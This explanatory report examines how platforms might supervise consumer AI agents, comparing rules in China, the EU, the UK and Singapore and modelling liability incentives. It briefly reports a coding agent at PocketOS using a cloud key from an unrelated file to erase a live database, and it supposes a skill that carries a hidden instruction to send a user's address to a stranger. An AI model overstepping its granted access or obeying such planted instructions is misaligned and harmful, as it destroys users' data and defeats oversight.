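# Platforms as front-line supervisors of consumer AI agents

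## Who are the platforms, and what would they supervise?

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a private person, such as buying, booking or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Some governments, including China's, sort AI agents by risk and leave the low-risk ones, which include most consumer agents, largely to platforms. A platform is a company whose service hosts, distributes or runs agents, whether its own or others', or whose service agents act on. It is a front-line supervisor when it is the first to set rules for agents, check them, detect breaches and punish them, while the state only backs it up or steps in later. App stores already do this for apps, and social networks for posts. Supervising an agent involves more risks than supervising a post, because an agent can spend its user's money and sign in to the user's accounts.

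### What a consumer agent does

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, notes around ten competing definitions in a single report from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The summary in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. For supervision, the useful distinction is in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Chatbots leave the user to decide and act, whereas an agent may make the payment itself.

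How much an agent does alone is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) separates autonomy from ability and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can still ask before every purchase. Meta's shopping agent stops for final approval, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), while a Mastercard product of September 2026 lets cardholders waive it. Few shoppers seem eager to waive approval. In a survey Sataua cites, 7% of British and American fashion buyers would let an assistant buy without it under conditions set in advance.

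For example, a two-person firm might build a shopping agent and submit it to an agent store, a catalogue from which users install agents or add-ons for agents. A user installs it from the store through an app on her phone and types that she needs a kettle by Friday for no more than £40. The agent runs on the servers of an agent provider, a company that offers an agent to consumers and usually runs it on its own machines. Here the provider is a large AI company whose assistant hosts the small firm's product. A language model on those servers breaks the request into steps and loads a skill, which is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. This skill searches for discount codes and was written by someone neither the user nor the two developers have met. The agent then opens a retail site, compares kettles, signs in to the user's account,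 fills the basket and pays with a card number reserved for the agent.

The purchase can go wrong in different ways. The model may misread a page and order a kettle with the wrong plug. The discount skill may contain a hidden instruction to send the user's address to a stranger. The developers may take commission from one retailer, so that the agent passes over the cheapest offer; the CMA calls this the risk that the agent is not a "faithful servant". Or the agent may buy the kettle the user wanted from a retailer whose terms forbid automated purchases.

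None of this makes the agent high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk class covers certain regulated products and their safety components, plus eight listed areas of use, which include education and the administration of justice but not shopping.

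### Five places to supervise from

Five kinds of company are involved in the kettle purchase and could supervise it. They would supervise the two developers and the author of the skill.

| Position | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it earns money from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | The user's request, each step the agent takes, and each page or reply that reaches it | A single step, the whole agent, the user's account | Subscribers; developers who pay to use its model; sometimes sellers |
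| Agent store | The developers' identity, the package they submit, the tools they declare, complaints | A listing, an update, new installations | Often nobody directly: a full catalogue makes the owner's assistant worth subscribing to |
| Operating system or app store | The app at review, and the permissions it requests on the phone | The app's distribution and its access to the phone's data and functions | Device buyers; app developers, through commission on digital sales |
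| Site where the agent acts | The visit, the sign-in, the basket and the order | The visit, the order, the user's account | Shoppers, outside sellers and advertisers |
| Payment network | The card credential, the merchant and the amount; in newer schemes, the user's instruction | The payment, and the agent's ability to pay at all | Banks, through fees that grow with card spending |

The provider has the widest view of what an agent does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that whoever runs an agent can by default see all its inputs and outputs, while the operator of a tool or website sees only its own part of the exchange. But the provider may choose not to look, and some cloud companies promise business customers that they will keep no logs. Users can also run agents on their own hardware, without the provider's involvement. Judging a step is also harder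 than seeing it, and it gets harder once the agent is running.

An agent store receives an agent before any user does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened its store to outside developers in December 2025. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) gives ordering groceries as one use. OpenAI is therefore both store and provider, so it can combine what it learns when it admits an app with what it sees when people use it. A store that only distributes skills for other companies' agents cannot observe those skills in use.

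The owner of the phone's operating system is further removed from the purchase. It can refuse the app or deny it the user's contacts, but the agent compares kettles on a remote server, and an agent that works through a web browser needs no app. Apple and Google also take no commission on physical goods, so a bad kettle costs them little. They have their own assistants, though, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, a law firm's briefing, records a concern that companies controlling operating systems might favour their own agents over rivals'.

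Retail sites have the bluntest power, which is to block agents altogether. Existing law and terms of service give them practically unlimited discretion to do so, according to Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They see a standard forming in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs permission from the site as well as from the user. Retailers use this discretion very differently. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported that QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocks outside agents and builds its own. Walmart takes a middle course, in which its own agent takes over the basket when a shopper picks one of its items inside Google's Gemini. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that an agent inside a user's account may simply represent her, rather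 than being an outsider asking for entry, as is usually assumed. A ban would then restrict how she exercises rights she already has.

Payment networks are building the most elaborate controls. Visa requires an agent provider to register, directly or through an intermediary, and issues payment tokens, which stand in for the card number. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025) describes tokens that work only for one authorised agent, and a real-time check of each agent purchase against the consumer's limits. Mastercard's equivalent lets the cardholder cap spending or restrict the choice of retailers, and keeps a record of what she authorised. These controls are well suited to enforcing the £40 limit but poorly suited to preventing the purchase of the wrong plug, because an ordinary card payment includes the merchant and the amount but usually no description of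 the item. They also bind only agents that pay by card, and in the British trial reported in TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*, an agent paid straight from a bank account.

### The work of supervision

Front-line supervision consists of six tasks: making rules, checking agents at admission, monitoring them afterwards, imposing sanctions, hearing appeals, and reporting to the authorities or the public. OpenAI's store for plugins, its word for add-ons including skills, provides examples of most of these tasks.

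OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* allow plugins to sell only physical goods, ban categories such as prescription drugs and weapons, and require a plugin to act only within the task the user has authorised. They also forbid descriptions that manipulate the model into preferring one plugin over another, and they forbid evading another site's access controls. Buying the kettle from a retail site that bars agents would therefore break the plugin store's rules as well as the retailer's.

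To be admitted, developers verify their identity and label each tool by whether it changes anything and whether the change could be destructive or irreversible. A tool that searches for a kettle is labelled read-only, unlike one that orders it. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI also uses automated scans and a review team. If a plugin connects to the developer's own server, the team asks for five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should decline, a demonstration account and a video. After publication, OpenAI scans that server daily. If a scan flags a changed tool, OpenAI holds back the change and keeps the previously approved description in use.

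Those scans examine the tools themselves. Monitoring an agent's actions falls more naturally to the provider. Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring works best for catching breaches of clear rules, such as a spending cap or a limit on which tools an agent may use. The provider could pause a suspicious action until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends a card.

Sanctions range from a held update to removal from the store. A developer whose plugin OpenAI rejects can appeal by replying to the rejection email, and can contest an automated finding through a form, though automatic updates stop during the appeal. These appeals are for developers, so a user who receives the wrong kettle has to seek a refund from the retailer or her bank.

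Reporting depends on tying an action to a particular agent. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers so that a regulator that hears of a scam could match the transaction to an agent and ask its provider to investigate or shut the agent down. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces how later proposals extend the idea to incident reports, rollback of harmful actions, and login standards that carry an agent's credentials alongside its user's.

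### Four forms of liability

How hard a platform works at these tasks depends partly on intermediary liability, the rules on when a platform is legally responsible for what its users do. Legislators can choose from four basic forms of these rules and often combine them.

Immunity means the platform is not liable for what others do through it, even if it knew. The best-known example is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, and a separate clause protects removals made in good faith. A store that hosts the rogue discount skill could plausibly invoke Section 230 for the skill's text. The provider has a weaker claim to immunity because the words and clicks its own model produces are arguably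 not someone else's information.

Notice and takedown protects a platform from liability if it removes unlawful material once told of it. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 does this for copyright, and the EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar rule to all illegal content. If a researcher reports the discount skill, the store must act quickly or lose its protection. The rule works for material that stays up, such as a listing, but removing a listing doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

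A duty of care, or systems duty, requires the platform to run reasonable processes against foreseeable harm. A platform would not breach it by letting through one bad skill, but might by never scanning skills at all. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 takes this approach, as does the Digital Services Act where it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a related test for agents in the law of civil wrongs, under which care must be part of the agent's design. Under that test, a single permission prompt at set-up would do little to show care if the agent then acts for weeks, and missing logs would count against whoever controlled the logging.

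Strict liability makes the platform pay for harm however careful it was. Product liability is the usual example, and courts disagree about when it applies to platforms. In 2020 a California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery from an outside seller. A year later, the Texas Supreme Court refused to treat Amazon as the seller in a similar case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not losses such as paying too much for a kettle.

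Other parties may be liable as well. Under the CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is as responsible for an AI agent that deals with its customers as it would be for an employee, even if another firm built the agent. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but Srinivasan (2026) points out that how liability is split when several developers' agents contribute to the same harm remains unsettled. Payment networks have not settled who is liable either. When Fortune asked who would pay for a purchase outside the user's instructions, Mastercard pointed to its authorisation record and did not name anyone.

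Scholars differ on how much new law this calls for. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch wants targeted refinements to the law of civil wrongs rather than an overhaul, and sees the distinctive problems in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, above all for the developers of the underlying models. The kettle purchase looks simple to the user, but it involves a complex system in Herbosch's sense if a skill's author, two developers and a model company all contributed to the mistake.

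### Two ways to be wrong

Over-removal, or a false positive, means blocking or deleting something lawful and harmless. Under-enforcement, or a false negative, means leaving in place something that breaks the law or the platform's own rules. Lobo, a risk officer at Visa, says that a retailer protects its business when it blocks a malicious bot but loses a sale when it blocks an authorised agent.

Suppose a store receives 1,000 skills, 20 of them harmful. A strict scan catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It blocks 18 harmful skills and 49 harmless ones, so almost three-quarters of the skills it blocks are harmless. A looser setting might catch 60% of the harmful skills and wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless ones. The store would then block about 10 harmless skills and let 8 harmful ones through.

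The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a skill is harmful, *H* the damage if it stays, and *B* the loss from blocking it if it is harmless. Blocking makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. Slight suspicion is therefore enough to block a skill that can empty a bank account, but not one that tidies a shopping list.

A platform, though, weighs only the losses it bears itself. Immunity removes most of the legal consequences of missing a harmful skill, but the platform can still lose customers. Notice and takedown makes ignoring a complaint riskier for the platform than complying with a false one. Strict liability puts *H* on the platform while much of *B* stays with developers and users, which favours over-removal. A systems duty can address both missed harmful skills and wrongful removals, provided the regulator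 measures both. Changing the removal threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the store needs a scan that distinguishes harmful from harmless skills more accurately.

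## Which governments leave low-risk agents to platforms?

China has stated in a policy document that platforms should help govern low-risk agents. The European Union places few duties on such agents, which has nearly the same effect. British regulators deal directly with the company that supplies an agent, which they hold responsible. Singapore offers voluntary advice to organisations that deploy agents. The United States has no federal statute on AI agents, and its AI AGENT Act is still a draft.

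### China's two tiers

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes an English translation.

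Point 11 divides agents by where people use them and how much effect they could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulator decide which uses to permit. They can also require filing (registration with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For "lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work", the government relies on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, on platforms to govern, and on the industry to regulate itself.

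Point 13 gives some idea of what platform governance means. The authorities are to guide development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers towards fair platform rules, user agreements and privacy policies. These should clearly state the obligations that agent suppliers and users have to each other. Industry associations and large companies are to write common rules on matters such as algorithms, intellectual property and fair competition.

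Under Point 14, industry organisations would also run voluntary credit ratings for platforms and developers. A company could lose standing for abusing technology, inducing people to buy, advertising falsely or concealing defects. A clear example would be a developer that advertised its shopping agent as impartial while taking commission from one retailer.

These three points deal mainly with making rules, one of the six tasks of front-line supervision. They give Chinese platforms a broad remit but do not specify how often a platform should check an agent after admitting it, what it must do about a harmful agent, where a developer or user can appeal, or who should receive the reported information.

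Some principles apply in both tiers. Under point 6, developers and regulators are to distinguish decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it. Point 4 proposes exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and list their developers and capabilities. These identities resemble the identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed.

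A shopping agent's tier is less clear. Point 11 names entertainment and office work but not shopping. In its commentary, Geopolitechs places consumer uses in general in the lower tier and expects stricter treatment for agents in finance, medicine and government. An agent that chooses a kettle and then pays for it combines a consumer use with a financial one, so it could belong to either tier.

### Pledges and legal force

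Chinese companies have begun to make the pledges that the lower tier relies on. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. The first signatories included 31 companies, among them Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The association released a separate pact for mini-programs, small apps that run inside a larger one.

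A broader pact followed on 4 November, when 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four concern trust, security, internal governance and user protection. The other four mainly promote the technology, for example by connecting different companies' agents and spreading agents through manufacturing and commerce.

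The founders agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public, but neither TechNode nor ChinaTechNews reports any penalty for a signatory that breaks its promises. The November pact is closer to the state than the term "self-discipline" suggests. It was led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under one of the three bodies that issued the Opinions.

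The Opinions are policy guidance rather than binding rules. Xinhua, the state news agency, called them "guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Under point 11, the authorities may require filing, testing and recalls only in accordance with laws, regulations and standards, so the power to do so must come from outside the Opinions. The Opinions also cannot create administrative penalties, because Chinese law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to do that.

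A claim that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026 appears to be mistaken, because their governance points contain no such date. The mistake probably comes from separate rules on humanlike AI, which did take effect that day. It was easy to make because, according to a TechNode headline, the chatbots Doubao and Qwen were due to shut down agent features on the same date.

Companies still have reason to follow the Opinions, because the Cyberspace Administration of China also oversees the filing of AI models that serve the public, and few companies would want to annoy it. But the government also has a reason to keep the rules for the lower tier light. In the administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cited the national target of more than 70% adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar products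 by 2027.

### The European Union's gap

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, but it does not appoint platforms to supervise the lowest tier. It bans a few practices, including some kinds of harmful manipulation, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For most other systems, it requires little more than transparency. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must let them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the shopping agent writes to a small shop to ask which plug a kettle has, the shopkeeper should be able to tell that the message comes from an AI.

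The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for everything else in this tier. These codes are the nearest European counterpart to the Chinese pacts. National authorities can still investigate any AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties for those models.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, mainly affects high-risk systems. It would postpone the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for regulated products. A commentary on AIhub describes this as part of a "regulatory retreat". The delay changes little for an ordinary shopping agent, since those duties did not apply to it anyway. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, which the commentary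 also counts as a retreat, matters more to consumers because the directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault in court.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some companies front-line supervisors, but lawyers dispute whether it applies to agents. It covers intermediary services, which transmit, temporarily store or host information that their users provide. Hosting services must act on reports of illegal content and explain their decision to any user whose content or account they restrict, in a "statement of reasons". Online platforms, hosts that also spread users' material to the public, must also hear complaints about their decisions. The duties on systemic risk apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

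The argument against counting an agent as an intermediary is that no user supplied its decision to buy a particular kettle. This resembles the argument against giving the agent's provider Section 230 immunity. The argument in favour is that agents do much of the work of services the DSA already covers. An agent that searches the web for kettles resembles a search engine, and one that passes on its user's message resembles an email service. An agent may do both within a minute, so whether it counts as an intermediary may depend on which function it is performing.

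If the DSA doesn't cover an agent, its provider doesn't have to give users a statement of reasons under that law when it blocks their requests. But the provider also loses the DSA's protection from liability for unlawful material it did not know about.

An agent store is an easier case because it hosts packages from outside developers and shows them to the public, as Apple's App Store and Google Play do. The Commission has designated both app stores as very large online platforms. The DSA would therefore probably cover the listing of the rogue discount skill, even if it does not cover what an agent does after loading the skill.

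### The UK holds the supplier responsible

No British law sorts agents into tiers. Existing laws apply according to what a product does, and four regulators enforce them. The CMA handles consumer protection and competition, the Information Commission (ICO) handles personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handles financial services, and Ofcom handles online safety and telecoms. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

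On 30 October 2026 the four regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how these laws apply to consumer agents, which they call personal AI agents. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) quotes, from a press report, the statement's central message that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

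The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November, in a letter published by the DRCF (2026). They complained that some companies had not come to them early enough. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their finding that "engagement has not been consistently early or open" across the four bodies. KBY Technologies, relying on two published summaries, reports that the regulators expect companies to do the following before launch:

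- find out whether the service needs authorisation or registration;
- assess the risks of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations, and put safeguards in place;
- leave users in control and explain the risks that are specific to agents.

A company that changes its product must assess it again. Banks and phone companies that make deals with agent providers keep their duties to their customers.

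Meta's Muse was the first big test. The agent had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). On 24 November, it became the first agent product that a Big Tech company had launched in the UK, according to *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026).

Meta had told the CMA of its plans, and the two discussed for several weeks how to respect consumers' legal rights. On launch day, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had since changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer, but it did not list the changes. The CMA is still in talks with Meta, plans to review how Muse works in practice, and has opened a form where people can describe their experience of any AI agent.

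Before the launch, the ICO had also set out Meta's duties, in particular to let users and the wider public understand and control how Muse uses their data. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the regulator examine the technology and users' experience and feedback.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) drew the sharpest line. The question of a licence arises when an agent stops giving information and starts moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions, as *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains. A company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out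 expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA also asked financial firms to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by an agent at all.

The British approach gives businesses a strong reason to comply. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The talks also changed Meta's terms before any British consumer had accepted them, which a notice-and-takedown rule could not have done.

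But the talks depended on Meta coming forward, and the ICO's monitoring scheme depends on Meta's continued cooperation. The talks also took several weeks for a single product from one of the world's largest companies. Regulators could hardly repeat that for every skill an outside developer writes, so in practice the agent provider or store would still check those first. No UK rule delegates this work to platforms, but nobody else is an obvious candidate to do it.

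Some of the checking also falls to users. The CMA advises people to look at their agent's settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and suggests they may want to start slowly. This is sensible advice, but the CMA also observes that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about a product's limits and risks.

It is unclear how well existing law will work. *AI shopping agents*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, calls the application of UK consumer law to such agents "uncertain and untested". Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that the ICO told the government in October that current methods of training foundation models make compliance with data protection law technically difficult. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code on agents, which could eventually replace some of the case-by-case talks.

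Loosemore knows of no senior figure in government who has published a position on how agents may use public services on a citizen's behalf. He argues that if the government waits, large technology companies will set the norms to suit themselves. A mistaken benefits claim could do much more harm than a mistaken kettle order, and a refund would not put it right.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

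Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations that deploy agents, whether they built or bought them. It recommends that they limit in advance what an agent can reach, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give users enough information to use it responsibly. Organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

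Singapore's scheme gives platforms no special position. An agent provider would follow the advice like any other organisation that deploys agents, and less of it would apply to a store that only lists other people's skills. Singapore's approach is therefore closer to Britain's than to China's, although its authorities rely on advice, whereas British regulators can impose fines.

### Does a low-risk sector mean a low-risk agent?

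Sorting agents by sector is easy to administer because a company knows whether it sells to hospitals or to shoppers. But the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access and whether anyone can undo its actions.

An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows the problem. In April 2026, a coding agent working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, had trouble with a login credential. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts how the agent came across a key to the company's cloud hosting in a file that had nothing to do with its task. With that key it erased the volume where the live database was stored. Software development can be classed as office work, one of the two examples of lower risk in point 11. Brinsa concludes that responsibility should rest with the people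 who gave the agent its instructions and access.

In its Q&A, the Cyberspace Administration of China named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks of agents, and attributed them to the agents' autonomy and high level of permissions. Its examples of agents included phone assistants, which many people use for entertainment and everyday tasks. An assistant with access to its owner's messages and bank app still has that access when she is using it to choose a film.

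The table compares five imaginary agents. The second column shows the tier in which a sorting by sector like China's would probably place them.

| Agent | Probable tier by sector | A serious mistake | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts office memos for a person to check | Lower | A false statement in a draft | Yes, before the memo goes out |
| Manages a small firm's files and cloud accounts | Lower | Deletes customer records | Only if a separate backup exists |
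| Compares kettles and leaves the purchase to the user | Lower | Recommends a poor kettle | Yes, before she buys |
| Buys kettles with a stored card and address | Lower | Sends the address to a stranger | No |
| Explains the terms in a pension statement | Sensitive | Misleads the user about a fee | Usually, if she checks before acting |

A sector-based rule puts the first four agents in the same category, although two of them can do lasting damage. It also treats the pension agent more strictly than the one that can delete a firm's records.

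Many consumer agents also work across sectors. The law firm Ashurst describes an example from the CMA's research in which one agent tracks prices, negotiates offers, switches the consumer between providers and makes purchases. The agent could switch the consumer to the wrong provider or steer her because of a hidden incentive. The safeguards the CMA suggests include mandatory confirmation. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example from a March 2026 DRCF paper, in which a retail assistant could concern all four British regulators at once.

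Scale adds to the problem. Suppose an agent has 11 million users, as Muse had in North America, and each of them buys one item a week through it. If one purchase in 10,000 goes wrong, that makes 1,100 bad purchases a week. Each may be trivial, but a regulator that looks at each purchase separately would miss the total.

Another option is to sort agents by what they can do. According to the law firm Wiggin, businesses want regulators to base duties on a system's function and level of autonomy. The DRCF's March paper includes a five-level scale of autonomy, from "tool" to "autonomous actor", as Ashurst reports. But autonomy alone is too narrow a measure, because an agent that asks before every payment can still leak an address while it searches. *Governing AI Agents*, from the Indian research centre CeRAI, adds tool use, multi-step action, influence and adaptability to the features that make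 agents hard to govern.

Singapore's framework comes closest to a usable test. Under it, organisations should consider an agent's field of use, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. The FCA similarly distinguishes between informing and acting in finance. China could build on point 6 of its Opinions, which already separates decisions by how much authority the agent needs.

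Governments should still consider an agent's sector when they assess its risk. A wrong answer about a drug dose can injure a patient even if the system has no power to act, and the EU's high-risk list exists partly for such cases. The better rule would put an agent in the stricter tier if either its sector or its powers made it high-risk.

Such a rule is harder to apply than a list of sectors because an agent's powers can change from one day to the next. For example, a user may install a payment skill on an agent that previously only kept her shopping list. The store or the agent provider can detect that change at once, but a regulator would normally have to learn of it from them.

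## Why would a regulator rely on platforms, and when should that work in theory?

A regulator relies on platforms because they can see and stop conduct that it cannot. Whether they do this well depends largely on what a platform earns by keeping an agent, what it loses if the agent turns out to be harmful, and what it loses by removing a harmless one. Lawyers and economists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, looking first at accountants and employers and later at websites.

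### The case for delegation

The agent provider can follow every step of the kettle purchase, but a regulator would probably learn of a leaked address only if the user noticed and complained. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes online platforms as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. It adds that platforms' records help to flag suspicious patterns in advance and to reconstruct what went wrong afterwards.

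A platform can also act within a day. Suppose 500 people a day install the rogue discount skill. If the store removes it one day after the first report, 500 more people are exposed. If a regulator needs two months to investigate, hear the author's side and issue an order, 30,000 more people are exposed.

The skill's author may also be anonymous, abroad or penniless. Economists call people who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof", and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. A store can remove the skill without knowing who wrote it. Curl and Rozenshtein also note that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. That favours a store that scans every submission over a court that imposes a huge fine on the rare author it can reach.

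The economic argument is that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, known as the cheapest cost avoider or least-cost avoider. A reviewer at the store might need two hours to inspect the discount skill. If 10,000 users each spent ten minutes inspecting it, they would spend more than 1,600 hours in total, and most of them would not understand the code.

But the cheapest avoider is sometimes the user, who can spot the wrong plug by glancing at the order before she approves it. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that people will often disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. They would make platforms responsible for suspicious purchasing patterns and for requests that plainly break the rules, but not for harms that platforms lack the information to prevent or for judgement calls that platforms cannot make reliably at scale.

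Delegation also saves the state money. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how US regulators in several industries make large firms police their business partners. The firms must write contracts that let them inspect their partners, and must pressure or punish partners for violations. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators with few resources. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) credits such intermediaries with allowing American law to regulate the internet lightly while curbing the worst harms.

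### Kraakman's four conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the standard test for this kind of arrangement. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper, in his sense, prevents misconduct by refusing to cooperate, whereas a whistleblower reports it. He argued that gatekeeping is likely to succeed under four conditions:

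1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that the state can realistically impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Gatekeeping by platforms is most useful where direct penalties are weak. The CMA can find and fine a large agent provider. It can also find the two developers who take a hidden commission, provided the store has verified their identity, but a firm that small may close instead of paying. Courts are unlikely to deter the author of the discount skill, so the skill is the best candidate for gatekeeping. The kettle with the wrong plug is the worst candidate, because it involves no serious misconduct and a refund usually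 fixes the problem.

**Weak private incentives.** A provider whose agents visibly emptied bank accounts would lose subscribers quickly, even without a legal duty. But a user who pays £4 too much because of a hidden commission will probably never find out, and the provider may even receive a share. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that American courts and legislators have relied too readily on the market to make platforms police bad actors. This criticism applies most strongly to harms that users cannot see.

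Kraakman's condition of reliable prevention requires a platform to be both able and willing to stop misconduct. A skill author rejected by one store can try a laxer one, or post the skill on a website for users to install by hand. The agent's provider is harder to avoid, because a skill must run on the provider's servers to reach people who use the agent there. Card networks are also hard to avoid for anyone who wants to be paid by card, but they cannot detect a skill leaking an address. A provider could detect a skill steering users to a retailer, but it would have a reason to ignore this if it earned commission from that retailer.

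**Reasonable cost.** Enforcing the £40 limit costs almost nothing, since a program only has to compare two numbers. To show that an agent favours one retailer, a platform would need many test purchases and a standard for judging which kettle is the best buy. The platform's mistakes also cause losses, mainly for developers and users whose harmless agents it blocks.

The market does little to prevent the hidden commission, which is a reason to impose a legal duty, but the provider may be unwilling to look for it and may find it expensive to prove. The discount skill fits Kraakman's conditions much better, provided that the gatekeeper is the company that runs the agent rather than one of many stores.

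### A model of the platform's choice

A simple model shows why it is hard to write a rule that gives a platform the right incentives. Suppose an agent brings society a benefit *b* and, with probability *p*, also causes harm *h*. The agent should stay on the platform if its expected harm, *p* × *h*, is less than *b*, which means *p* must be below *b*/*h*. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 200, the threshold is 5%.

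The platform instead weighs the margin *m* it earns by keeping the agent against the amount *L* it expects to pay if the agent proves harmful, so it keeps the agent if *p* is below *m*/*L*. The margin is usually smaller than *b*, because users and developers receive much of the benefit. Suppose *m* is 1. If the law makes the platform pay for all the harm, *L* is 200 and the platform removes any agent whose probability of harm exceeds 0.5%. If the platform is nearly immune from liability and *L* is only 5, it keeps agents whose probability of harm is as high as 20%.

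A fully liable platform removes an agent that has a 1% chance of being harmful, even though the agent's expected value to society is 10 − 2 = 8. A nearly immune platform keeps an agent that has a 10% chance of being harmful, even though its expected value to society is 10 − 20 = −10. Both platforms judge the probabilities correctly, but each chooses what is best for itself.

One remedy is to make the platform pay a penalty *w* whenever it removes an agent that turns out to be harmless. Keeping the agent is now worth *m* − *pL* to the platform, and removing it is worth −(1 − *p*)*w*. The platform therefore keeps the agent if *p* is below (*m* + *w*)/(*L* + *w*). With full liability, a penalty of about 9.5 restores the 5% threshold.

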